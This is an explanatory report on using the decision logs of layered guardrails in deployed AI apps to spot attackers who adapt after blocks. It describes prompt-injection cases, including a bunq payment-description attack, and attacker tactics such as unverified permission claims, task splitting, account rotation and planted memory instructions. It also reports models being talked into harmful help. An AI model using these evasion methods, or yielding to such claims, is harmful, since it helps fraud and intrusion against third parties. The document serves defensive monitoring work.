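# Detecting attackers who learn from blocked requests: using the logs of layered security controls in deployed AI applications

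## What is an adaptive attacker, and why is one blocked request not enough to find one?

An adaptive attacker changes the next request based on what happened to earlier ones. Here the target is a deployed AI application, a language model that a company has connected to its own data and programs and opened to customers or staff. Operators seldom rely on the model alone, so they put controls around it. A control is any component that can allow, block or alter a request, a response or a tool call (the model's instruction to another program, such as a database lookup). Layered controls are several controls in sequence. A control's verdict is its decision about one request, with a score if it gives one. The decision log is the time-ordered record of every control's verdicts, including the allows.

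Attackers can learn from refusals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked actor whose request Google's Gemini model refused. The actor tried again under a different pretext, got help, and reused that pretext in later work. Google adds that the same prompts would have been harmless from someone who really was what the actor claimed to be. Most services also have a low base rate of hostile users (their share of all users, before considering any evidence), so many blocked requests come from other people.

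### One request through four controls

A bank's app might contain a customer assistant protected by four controls, applied in this order: an input filter, the model's own refusal, a policy check on tool calls, and an output filter. This arrangement is ordinary. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation for a widely available toolkit, describes input, execution and output "rails" at the same points, plus one for retrieved documents and one for the course of the conversation.

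A user of this assistant wants other customers' data. They log in under their own name and ask for last month's payments on the account ending 4471, which belongs to a stranger.

The input filter receives the text of the message. Honest customers type the same sentence every day about their own accounts, so the filter gives it a low score and lets it through. The filter could hardly do better, because the text doesn't show who owns account 4471.

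The model then receives the message, along with the bank's instructions and the conversation so far. It might well have refused if the user had written "my neighbour's account", but this message gives it no reason to, so it calls the transactions tool. A model's refusal is an awkward control because it usually arrives as plain prose with no score, and someone has to work out afterwards that it was a refusal. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a commercial-style filter in front of a model, used keywords for this. When the unfiltered model answered harmless prompts, the keywords flagged three replies as refusals, but one of them was a helpful answer about pineapples joining political parties.

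The policy check runs only when the model tries to use a tool. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a check of this kind. It applies fixed rules to the tool's name and arguments and returns allow, review (a person has to approve) or block. Any one blocking rule is enough to block the call. The bank's version compares the account number in the call with the logged-in customer's accounts, finds no match, and blocks the call.

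The output filter checks the finished reply just before the customer receives it. It looks for confidential data, among other things, and *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that it can stop a bad reply even after an attack has influenced the model. This time the reply is an apology, so the filter passes it. If the policy check had missed the call, the reply would have contained a stranger's payments, and the filter would have had no record of how they got there.

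So one attempt at theft leaves three clean verdicts and one block, and it can leave even less. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists fifteen routes by which an agent's decision can turn into an action, and concludes that five of them bypass any combination of controls outside the operating system's kernel. For example, a gateway can inspect a tool request in full and still miss a network connection that the agent's code opens directly. Monitoring in the kernel catches nearly everything, but its records hold no message content. Most of these findings were derived by reasoning, and the experiments tested only four of the fifteen routes. Still, a control can check only what passes through it, so an empty decision log is weak evidence that nothing happened.

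### Stateless and stateful judgement

A stateless control judges the t-th request, x_t, on its own by computing C(x_t), which is 1 for reject and 0 for allow. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) uses the notation C(x_t, S_(t-1)) for a stateful classifier, where S_(t-1) is a summary of everything before the current request. The summary starts as an empty S_0, and after each request the classifier updates it to S_t = U(S_(t-1), x_t). The defender chooses what S contains and how U changes it. A monitor that reads the decision log would naturally store each request in S, along with the verdicts of all four controls.

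The first formula does not include earlier requests. C returns the same answer if request 100 repeats request 1 word for word, and if a few words differ, C evaluates the new wording without using request 1. If a control stops 99 per cent of hostile attempts and each attempt is an independent draw, the chance that at least one of a hundred gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. This calculation favours the defender by assuming independence, because an attacker who learns should do better on later tries.

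Many controls treat the whole conversation as the request x_t, so they can use earlier messages until the user opens a new chat. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor of this type in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. It caught essentially every attack that ran inside one conversation, while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of sessions. When the attack's parts were in separate conversations under separate accounts, the catch rate was about 20 per cent at modest false-positive rates.

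The state S can be as small as a single bit, such as the "taint" mark in *LivePI*. If a session already carries that mark, one rule sends a human any tool call that could move data. State can also be large, and the idea of using it to detect attacks is older than chatbots. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) deals with attackers who alter a picture slightly, over and over, until an image classifier mislabels it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner had found little hope in judging pictures one at a time, so their detector kept each account's recent queries and measured how close each new query was to the most similar earlier ones. If it was too close, the account was probably searching for a picture the classifier would mislabel.

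Keeping history by account works until the attacker opens a second account. A campaign is all the requests that one attacker makes towards one goal, over any number of sessions and accounts. A linked group is all the requests that the service can attribute to the same party by account, payment, device or other evidence. Ideally, a stateful monitor would have the whole campaign in S, but it only has the linked group, which may be a small part of the campaign.

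### Four people behind the same block

Suppose the bank's input filter has blocked a message and the security team has only that one log line. At least four kinds of people could have sent the message.

A blocked request may come from an honest user, such as a bank customer whose mother has just lost £400 and who asks how thieves get into other people's accounts. Wording like that can trigger a filter. In the *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* tests, the filter blocked 24 harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection built partly from innocent questions that sound dangerous, while the model behind it refused only three more. The customer will probably rephrase and try again, which is also what an adaptive attacker does after a block. But her changes lead to a question the bank is glad to answer, while an attacker changes the wording and keeps the same goal.

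The curious tester wants to see whether the assistant can be persuaded to break its rules, and isn't after anybody's payment history. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About a quarter said they had tried to get around a refusal, often out of curiosity, for fun or because they wanted the information. The figure comes from self-reports about general chatbots, and the share among a bank's customers could be quite different. But even if it were a tenth as large, a large bank would have many more curious testers than thieves.

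Another kind of attacker repeats one request, perhaps forty times, by hand or with a script. This might work, because a model's replies vary from one run to the next. But it also leaves forty near-identical lines in the log, which are easy to find by counting.

An adaptive attacker uses what a block reveals to change later requests. After the policy check stops the call for account 4471, the attacker changes something relevant to that decision in the next request, and a later request may get past a control that stopped the one before it. The log lines may all differ: some requests may look milder than the first, and every control may allow several of them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C expects attackers to need to refine their requests this way and recommends monitoring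 for failed tool calls, which could reveal an attack early.

All four look alike at the first block. The differences appear in later requests and in how each one relates to the verdict before it.

### When the account in the log belongs to the victim

So far the attacker has been the person typing. In a planted attack, which security people call indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the assistant will later read for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

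*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a controlled test at the Dutch bank bunq. Their security firm, Blue41, sent a bunq customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment's description field. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, it read the description and produced a phishing message that posed as the bank and asked the customer to log in again. Bunq had guardrails, but the description looked harmless when read by itself. The account comes from a company that sells monitoring, and it says the bank has since fixed the vulnerability.

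After an attack like that, a decision log would show the victim's account and an ordinary question from the victim. If a control blocks something, the log records the block against the victim's account, and a system that suspends accounts after several blocks will lock out the person it should protect. The attacker appears only as the sender of a transfer. A defender therefore has to group the evidence by the source of the text, because the same source may appear in many customers' sessions. The attacker may never learn whether a control blocked the attack, because the reply goes to the victim.

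Detection also depends on what a monitor judges. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on transcripts of direct attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking pieces, and of attacks that use planted instructions. On the planted attacks, monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while monitors that judged the agent's own actions scored 0.99. The 0.99 is probably too high, because those transcripts all used a single style of planted instruction and a language model wrote their endings, but even a considerably lower score would leave a clear gap.

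### Three measures

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor wrongly flags, and it means little unless the reader knows whether a case is a request, a conversation or a customer. Suppose 200 honest customers of the bank each have five conversations of ten requests, and the monitor flags 20 requests, each from a different customer. It has then flagged 0.2 per cent of requests, 2 per cent of conversations and 10 per cent of customers. Brown and colleagues count harmless conversations. Pramod and colleagues count harmless transcripts and allow the monitor to flag up to 10 per cent of them. That rate is tolerable in a benchmark, but at a bank with 50,000 conversations a day it would mean about 5,000 false alarms a day.

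Campaign recall is the share of campaigns in which the monitor catches at least one harmful request. If 40 attackers each send 50 harmful requests and the monitor catches one request from each of 30 attackers, campaign recall is 75 per cent, even though the monitor caught only 30 of the 2,000 requests. This is the right measure for finding attackers, but it can overstate how useful the monitor is, because a catch on the fiftieth request, after the attacker has taken the data, counts as much as a catch on the first.

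Time to detect makes up for this by counting the attacker's requests or steps before the first correct flag, so a flag on the twelfth request gives a time of 11. Campaigns that the monitor misses need a number too. Suppose a monitor faces three 50-request campaigns and flags one after 3 requests, flags another after 11, and misses the third. Averaging only the two detected campaigns gives 7, but a monitor could lower that average by missing more of the hard cases. Brown and colleagues score a miss as the full length of the attack, which makes the average here (3 + 11 + 50) / 3, or about 21.

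A flag can also come too early. Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first commitment to anything harmful and the moment it carries out the attacker's goal. In one of their transcripts, the agent commits at message 25 to sending an email that will harvest passwords, and at message 68 it mails the stolen data out. A flag at message 1 would interrupt harmless work, and one at message 71 would arrive after the data had left. The median window was ten messages in the direct attacks but only two in the planted ones, so a monitor that needs five messages of bad behaviour before flagging will usually be too late for a planted attack.

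## What do attackers learn from a block, and how do they change?

A block tells the attacker, at minimum, that the request did not get through. This yes-or-no answer often carries less than one bit of information. In information theory, an answer with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits. If 98 of every 100 hostile requests fail, one more failure carries only about 0.03 bits, because the attacker expected it, while a success carries about 5.6 bits. An attacker facing a strong control therefore learns most from the rare request that is allowed, which shows what to keep.

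Many services reveal more than whether a request was blocked. With the bank's four controls, a block by the input filter might arrive almost at once in fixed wording, because the model never ran. The model's own refusal takes about as long as an ordinary reply and reads like one. If the policy check stops a tool call, the customer may see a pause and then an error about account 4471. If the output filter acts, a reply may break off partway through. A user who can tell these apart sees five possible outcomes (one allow and four blocks) instead of two, which raises the maximum average information per request from 1 bit to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Knowing which control acted also helps the user guess which part of the request to change.

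### A small chance, repeated

The earlier calculation, in which a 1 per cent chance became 63 per cent over a hundred tries, uses a general formula. If each hostile request has the same independent chance a of getting past every control, the probability that at least one of R attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)^R. With a at 2 per cent and R at 100, the probability is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. At that value of a, the chance of at least one success passes 50 per cent on the 35th attempt, and the first success takes 50 attempts on average.

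Real attacks don't fit these assumptions, so the chance of success can be lower or higher than 87 per cent. A filter that always gives the same text the same score will block every copy of a request it has blocked once, so a hundred copies count as one attempt against that filter. The 2 per cent may also be an average across requests with very different chances of getting through. Suppose the controls always let through 2 per cent of the things attackers ask for and always block the rest. An attacker with one fixed goal then has a 2 per cent chance, however often they try. An attacker who learns from blocks has a better chance than 87 per cent.

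*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 839 people sent 461,640 emails to a simulated email assistant between December 2024 and April 2025. Each contestant played the outsider in a planted attack. The email had to reach the assistant among the messages it was reading for its user, get past a detector, and make the assistant send a message of the contestant's choosing. The organisers explained how each defence worked, told contestants after every submission which steps had succeeded, and imposed no penalty for failure. A real service reveals much less, so the results show what people can do with very good feedback.

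In the first phase, fewer than 1 per cent of about 371,000 submissions completed every step, but teams got through by trying repeatedly. At the most complex of the four levels, contestants had to extract a profit forecast from someone else's email. When the assistant ran on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, 60 per cent of the teams that took on Microsoft's text classifier at that level eventually beat it. Across all levels, teams that beat the classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success. The average was 159 against TaskTracker, which looks for a shift in the model's internal activity after it reads outside text, and 506 against an LLM judge, a language model instructed to flag injected commands.

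The averages leave out every team that gave up, and the teams that succeeded varied widely in how many tries they needed. If every team had the same unchanging chance on every try, as the formula assumes, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average. For the classifier it was 426, nearly five times the average of 89. Many teams must therefore have needed far fewer than 89 tries, while a few needed far more. Some of the quick successes probably came from teams that had already solved one version of the task and reused the email on the next, which is also a kind of learning. The quick teams are the greater worry for a defender, because a monitor that waits for 50 blocks will never flag an attacker who needs only ten.

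### Ten thousand attempts or forty

Each extra control makes it harder for an attacker who doesn't learn from blocks to get a request through. If four controls each miss one hostile request in ten, and their misses are unrelated, then 0.1^4 of hostile requests, or 1 in 10,000, gets past all four. An attacker sending fresh requests at random would need 10,000 of them on average to get one through.

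An attacker who can tell how far a request got can beat the controls one at a time. They change the request until it passes the input filter, which takes ten tries on average, then keep what worked and move on to the next control. Four such controls take about 40 tries. (The exact average is 37, because a request that passes one control meets the next in the same attempt.) In general, if each of k controls misses a share a of requests, the blind attacker needs 1/a^k attempts on average and the step-by-step attacker needs about k/a. A fifth control of the same quality would raise the first figure to 100,000 and the second to about 50.

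The figure of 40 depends on the attacker recognising partial success. If all blocks look alike, the attacker can't tell a request that passed three controls from one that passed none, and so can't build on the progress. This is the main argument for hiding which control acted. Hiding it may not be enough, though. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) describes a search that worked against strong filters using only block-or-allow answers, although it drew many flags.

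The figure of 40 also holds only if a change that helps an attacker against one control does no harm against the next. In the competition, it often did. The organisers let the assistant process even the emails that a detector had caught, to see what would have happened. Almost 19 per cent of the roughly 183,000 emails caught in the first phase made the assistant call its email tool, compared with only 4 per cent of the 180,000 that escaped detection. Instructions plain enough for the model to obey tend to be plain enough for a detector to notice, and when contestants disguised them, the model was less likely to obey. When evading one control makes it harder to get past another, the step-by-step attacker needs more than 40 attempts, perhaps many more.

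The figure of 10,000 is fragile for a different reason. It assumes that the controls miss requests independently, but two filters trained on similar examples will tend to miss the same ones. If all four controls missed exactly the same requests, the blind attacker would need ten attempts.

The team results for the profit-forecast task on GPT-4o-mini allow a rough check on whether the defences fail independently. The classifier was beaten by 60 per cent of teams, spotlighting (a way of marking outside text so that the model treats it as data) by 53 per cent, TaskTracker by 44 per cent and the LLM judge by 32 per cent. If those successes were unrelated, about 4.4 per cent of teams should have beaten all four together, but 16.6 per cent did. The comparison isn't clean, because a team that takes on the full stack is probably better than average. Even so, the stack looks about twice as hard to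 beat as the LLM judge, its strongest single defence, which is a real gain but much smaller than independence would predict.

The organisers adapted too. For a second phase, in March and April 2025, they strengthened the defences and added a blocklist that caught earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them. No contestant then beat all the defences combined on GPT-4o-mini. The attacks also changed. The original text classifier caught 60 per cent of the first-phase emails that had triggered the tool but only 42.5 per cent of the second-phase ones, while the original TaskTracker's rate rose from 76 to 90 per cent. A plausible explanation is that the blocklist drove contestants away from familiar wording, which hurt the classifier because it relies on wording but didn't hurt TaskTracker, which monitors the model's reaction. Abdelnabi and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed,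 because the organisers changed several defences at once and used only two of the four levels.

### Six changes and the traces they leave

After a block, an attacker can change the request or the circumstances in which it arrives. Each change leaves a trace in the decision log, but innocent activity can leave a similar one.

| What the attacker changes | What the decision log then holds | Who else leaves this trace |
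|---|---|---|
| Wording | Several requests with one meaning and different words, perhaps with falling scores | A customer rephrasing a question that a filter misread |
| Pretext or claim of permission | The same request again, now with a reason attached | Students, and security testers with real permission |
| Size of the task | A refusal, then smaller requests that pass and whose results fit together | Most programmers |
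| Account | One account goes quiet and another takes up the same goal or format | A customer who lost a password, or two colleagues on one project |
| Pace | Fewer requests per hour from each account, over more days or more accounts | Anyone who uses the service now and then |
| Surrounding traffic | The same number of blocks, thinly spread among ordinary requests | A business that sends many customers' requests through one account |

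Security teams have reported attackers making most of these changes in practice. Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis in August 2026 of prompt logs that coding assistants had saved on attackers' own computers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026.

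Reports like these are good evidence that attackers do these things, but a poor guide to how often, because they cover only attackers who were caught. Talos could read its logs because their owners had been careless with them, and Anthropic picked cases that were notable and new rather than typical. An attacker who succeeded on the third try and left may not appear in either source. The reports also don't count the honest users who leave the same traces.

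### New words and new stories

The simplest and most common change in these reports is for the attacker to claim permission. Talos found that most of the time, the attacker just claimed to be allowed to do what they were asking for, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or technical trickery in the logs.

One of its cases shows how little a request has to change to turn a refusal into an allow. An operator wanted help sending mail to tens of millions of addresses, using the name of a social site that had been active around 2010. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan close to phishing. The operator argued that the law permitted it, and the model gave some ground but kept its main objection. Then the operator said the addresses belonged to former members of the site. The model dropped the objection and suggested an innocent explanation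 for the names of the data files, which pointed to other companies' customers. A decision log would show the same goal in all three messages, with the verdict changing after the last one added a single claim that nobody checked.

The actor who posed to Gemini as a participant in a capture-the-flag contest (a hacking competition) made the same kind of change, and Google says the actor kept using this story for several weeks. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes similar behaviour by TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group. After safety responses interrupted its research for new malware, the group asked for much the same help while claiming to be a student with a final university project or, at other times, someone writing a paper or an international article.

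Some attackers in Anthropic's cases switched to milder wording instead. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to score radio staff, partly on political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral name and kept the scores. The operators of a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording for the same features. In China, a user linked to a municipal security service asked for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but the user prompted again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Anthropic doesn't publish the second prompt, so readers can't tell how much it differed from the first.

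Attackers repeat requests as well as rewording them. Only 208,095 of the competition's 461,640 submissions were distinct, so more than half repeated an email that someone had already sent. This is probably largely because teams often reused a successful approach on other versions of the task. A single attacker's log may therefore contain clusters of identical requests, with gradual changes from one cluster to the next.

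Attackers can also supply a cover story before any block. Talos found a Russian-speaking fraudster who had written a claim of permission into the model's persistent memory, a file that the tool loads at the start of every session. The fraudster described all targets as "pre-approved" and told the model not to refuse on ethical grounds. An attacker like this may have learned from refusals months earlier. Because later sessions start with the claim already loaded, their logs may not show the telltale sequence of a block followed by an excuse.

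Sometimes a model starts refusing only after it has already helped the attacker. Another operator in the Talos logs asked for tools to stress-test protection that he said he had developed for home networks. The model asked some questions and then built them. It began to object only as the conversation went on and a large number of devices connected. The operator, who seems to have controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, repeatedly insisted that they were his own virtual machines. The model kept refusing, but it had already delivered the basic attack tool. A monitor that started at the first refusal would have recorded his repeated attempts to persuade the model but missed the delivery of the tool.

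Claims of permission are hard to use as evidence because honest people make them too. The Talos logs included the workspace of what appeared to be a legitimate bug-bounty researcher, someone companies pay to find flaws in their systems. Its instructions listed which hosts the researcher could test, which to avoid, and the payment for each class of flaw. Less honest users also wrote "bug bounty", sometimes with success, but they could provide less when a model asked for the programme's web page or a written scope. A claim is therefore more useful as evidence when it comes with details that someone could check, although an attacker can invent those too.

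### Smaller pieces

Splitting a task leaves less evidence in the logs than rewording it, because allowing each piece may be the correct decision. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used free accounts to build surveillance malware and fake login pages. When the operator asked directly for plainly malicious help, Claude refused nine times out of ten. Anthropic's safeguards were less effective once the operator broke the project into what looked like ordinary web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for these fragments, so the size of the drop is unknown, but the order of events is informative because a cluster of refusals preceded the quiet, productive sessions.

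A weapons-engineering group in northern Yemen also spread its work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group used Claude to develop guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. That request would have looked like routine debugging to a stateless control.

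Attackers can build software that splits up an attack from the start. Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus that divided an intrusion among more than a dozen AI agents with separate roles, such as scouting or working on cloud systems, and 15 written playbooks. No agent had the whole objective, and the instructions favoured neutral verbs over aggressive ones. Talos found successful break-ins, mainly in South-East Asia, and little or no sign of model refusals. The toolkit was designed to get past controls that judge one request at a time. It triggered almost no blocks, so a monitor would have had almost no sequence of blocks to learn from and could have detected it only from the combined effect of the allowed requests.

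### New accounts, slower pace and mixed traffic

Attackers respond to bans much as they respond to blocks. One operator in Bangladesh, who produced invented news supporting the Awami League party, rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get round usage limits and detection. Whichever account it used, the operator's program requested the same package of 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic says it has built detection around the operation's behaviour because it expects new accounts.

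In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, including virologists working on dangerous viruses. The operator returned within days, and within weeks the platform was being developed using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

The largest account networks in the report were used for illicit distillation. Distillation is a standard technique for training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it covertly, at scale and without permission. It attributes such campaigns to several Chinese AI companies, which are also its competitors, mostly on evidence that outsiders can't inspect. Google (2026) also reports frequent attempts by private companies to extract its models' abilities, so Anthropic isn't the only source for the general phenomenon.

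Attackers can keep each account's request rate low by spreading work over many accounts. By Anthropic's count, Xiaomi sent more than 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts in 20 days. That averages about 13 requests per account per day, which a keen ordinary user might send. Anthropic doesn't say whether Xiaomi chose that pace in response to earlier blocks or simply had plenty of accounts. Alibaba's campaign was more conspicuous, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, which suggests that the second pool had been set up in advance.

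Attackers can also hide hostile requests among harmless ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If controls block 50 of an account's 100 hostile requests, its block rate is 50 per cent. Adding 4,900 ordinary requests lowers the rate to 1 per cent, though the log still holds all 50 blocks. A French-speaking hacktivist in the September report got cover more easily, by using other people's stolen access keys. The rightful owners' normal traffic surrounded the attacks, and any suspicion would have fallen on them first.

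The clearest example of learning in these reports is a test run by an AI company that Anthropic doesn't name. The company sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its internal reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, and the company then used the methods that had worked in a larger campaign. A decision log would show a burst of varied requests with a very high block rate, followed by a much larger number of similar requests that mostly passed. A security team watching only the block rate would have seen it fall when the larger campaign began, which would have looked like an improvement.

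Automation makes this kind of exploration practical. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers as moving from early experiments with generative AI to using it on an industrial scale, and a script can easily send 12,000 variations. Automation also lets attackers react quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign that it attributes to the company MiniMax, nearly half the campaign's traffic switched to the new model within 24 hours. No block caused the switch, so a sudden change shared across accounts can point to a coordinated campaign even when the controls allow every request.

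### When the blocks stop

When an attacker's requests stop after a run of blocks, the attacker may have given up or moved to a system with weaker controls. In the Talos logs, a Spanish-speaking operator spent a long time trying to get a model to find weaknesses in apps that run inside the Telegram messenger. The model resisted, so the operator switched to one without safety training, which did the work quickly. The first provider's log would have shown repeated attempts that then stopped, much as it would for a curious tester who got bored.

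Some attackers automate the switch to another model. Drawing on past refusals, the developer of the covert research platform set up the platform to send a more permissive model the biology prompts that Claude would probably refuse, and wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. From then on, Anthropic would have received the platform's harmless requests and fewer and fewer of those that trigger a control. Staff at Zhipu, another of the companies Anthropic accuses of distillation, also switched models. After Claude Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled their results, they moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

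An attacker can also learn on one system and use the results on another. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attack emails from the competition, unchanged, on models that the contestants had never faced. OpenAI's GPT-5, a later and much stronger model, still followed 22.8 per cent of them, and GPT-4o followed 58 per cent. If a thief had practised elsewhere before coming to the bank, the first hostile request in the bank's log might be one that works.

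## What should each control log, and how long should it be kept?

A monitor can use only what the controls saved at the time. An input filter that returns a yes or no saves only that answer unless an engineer sets it up to save more. The invented log below covers one bank customer's requests on one evening. The input filter blocks any request that scores 0.50 or more.

| Request | Time | Input filter | Model | Tool check | Output filter | What the customer saw |
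|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19:02 | block, 0.97 | not run | not run | not run | fixed notice after 0.1 s |
| 2 | 19:03 | block, 0.91 | not run | not run | not run | fixed notice after 0.1 s |
| 3 | 19:06 | block, 0.74 | not run | not run | not run | fixed notice after 0.1 s |
| 4 | 19:10 | allow, 0.46 | refusal | no call | allow | refusal in the model's own words after 3 s |
| 5 | 19:14 | allow, 0.41 | tool call | block | allow | apology after 4 s |
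| 6 | 19:15 | allow, 0.03 | answer | no call | allow | branch opening hours after 2 s |
| 7 | 19:21 | allow, 0.33 | tool call | block | allow | apology after 4 s |
| 8 | 19:27 | allow, 0.29 | tool call | allow | block | fixed notice after 6 s |

A count of failures would show only that seven of the eight requests failed. The log also shows that the first control blocked requests at the start of the evening and the last control blocked them at the end. Over the seven failed requests, the input filter's score fell from 0.97 to 0.29.

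In the table, "not run" means an earlier block kept the request from reaching the control, and "no call" means the model didn't try to use a tool, so the tool check had nothing to evaluate. If the log left these cells empty, a program reading it later might treat them as allow decisions, and the model would appear to have passed three requests that it never received.

### One row for each control

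Each control should write a row for every request it handles, and the program that routes requests should add the "not run" rows. Each field is needed for at least one kind of detection.

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Request identifier and sequence number | Nobody can match the tool check's block to the input filter's allow for the same request |
| Session and account identifiers | Eight requests from one customer look like one request from each of eight customers |
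| Linkage evidence, such as device, payment method or access key | A banned attacker returns on a new account with an empty history |
| Control name and version | A new release of a filter looks like a change of tactics |
| Threshold | Nobody can pick out the requests that only just passed |
| Score | The fall from 0.97 to 0.74 disappears, because both are blocks |
| Verdict, including "allow", "altered" and "not run" | Nobody can work out what share of an account's requests the controls stopped |
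| Reason category | Three blocks for account access look like three unrelated accidents |
| Delay, and what the user saw | Nobody can judge what the sender might have learned |
| Tool name and arguments | Two differently worded attempts on account 4471 look unrelated |
| Source of any retrieved text | A planted attack counts against its victim |
| Content hash or embedding | Repeated and reworded requests look new |

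The log needs to show what the user saw, because attackers react to that and can't see the verdict. Request 4 ended in a refusal and request 5 in an apology, both in the model's own words. If the two messages were similar, the sender may not have realised that a different control had acted. A change after request 5 would then be weaker evidence of learning than it would seem from the verdicts alone.

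The row for retrieved text should identify the document, web page or payment it came from and who supplied it. In the bunq test, the supplier would have been the sender of the €0.02 transfer.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. Identical texts always have the same hash, but changing one character produces an unrelated one. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. More than half of the emails in the *LLMail-Inject* competition were exact repeats, which hashes would have matched, but matching the reworded emails would have required embeddings. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so the row should also record which model produced the embedding.

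Neither a hash nor an embedding makes the log anonymous. A British account number has eight digits, so anyone who obtained plain hashes of account numbers could hash all 100 million possibilities and look for matches. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret that the bank stores elsewhere, prevents this. Embeddings are harder to protect because researchers have reconstructed short texts from them.

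### Why log the requests that passed?

Every control allows a fully successful attack request, so a log of blocks alone would omit it. In the bank's log, recording only blocks would also omit the input filter's scores for requests 4, 5, 7 and 8, which the filter allowed before other controls stopped them. Recording allows also shows what share of requests were blocked, which distinguishes six blocks in eight requests from six in eight hundred.

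A near miss is a request that a control allowed with a score just below its blocking threshold. If the bank counts scores from 0.40 up to 0.50, requests 4 and 5 are near misses for the input filter. Most near misses in a real log will be innocent. If 2 per cent of 500,000 daily requests fell in that band, the bank would have 10,000 near misses a day, too many for people to read. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes Cisco's production filters, for which people review a sample of detections and near misses, chosen by risk, novelty and potential effect on customers.

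The verdicts take up little storage. The bank has 50,000 conversations a day. With ten requests per conversation and four controls checking each request, that makes two million rows a day. At 500 bytes a row, that is one gigabyte a day, or about 180 gigabytes in six months. The text of the requests takes more space and is much more sensitive. A reasonable compromise is to keep verdict rows for every request, but text only for blocked requests, near misses and a random sample of the other allowed requests. Without the random sample, an attack that the filter scored at 0.05 would leave no text to examine.

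### When the control changes instead of the attacker

If the bank had released a new version of its input filter at 19:08, between requests 3 and 4, the new version rather than the sender might have caused the drop from 0.74 to 0.46.

If the two requests have the same hash, the text didn't change, so the control must have changed. If the texts differ, the team can check other customers' scores, because a new release can shift scores for all customers at once, while one person's rewording affects only their own. The best check is to run request 4 through the old version. If the old version gives it 0.72, the new release accounts for nearly all of the drop.

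Cisco's system is well suited to such comparisons. A released version of the filter never changes, and the team deploys each new version alongside it. Before moving customers to the new version, the team compares the two versions' false-positive rates, recall and share of requests flagged. For a new machine-learning model, the whole process takes days to weeks.

Rescoring needs the original text, which is the best reason to keep it at least until the next release is stable. When customers' own prompts aren't available, Swanda and colleagues compare versions on synthetic or previously captured prompts. This can reveal a general shift, but it can't explain what happened to a specific account at a specific time.

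The threshold needs its own field because a team can change it without releasing a new version. At a threshold of 0.45, the filter would have blocked request 4, which scored 0.46, before the model could refuse it. The model's rows should include its version and a hash of the bank's instructions to it, because a change to either can make the model refuse more or less often.

### Running the controls that a block skipped

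Requests 1 to 3 never reached the model, so nobody knows whether it would have refused them. This makes the refusal of request 4 hard to interpret. The model might have refused all four, or the new wording that got past the filter may also have triggered the refusal. The gap also distorts statistics about the model. It refused one of the four hostile requests that reached it, but the filter had already removed the three most blatant.

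Shadow evaluation means running a control to record its verdict without acting on it. When the input filter blocks request 1, the customer gets the usual notice at the usual speed. The bank then sends a copy of the request to the model and records what the later controls would have done. The tools must stay off during this run, or the bank could carry out the theft it had just blocked. If the model proposes a tool call, the tool check judges the call and the run normally ends there, because without the tool's result the model can't write the reply that the output filter would have checked. The bank could supply an invented result, but then the output filter's verdict would depend partly on that result.

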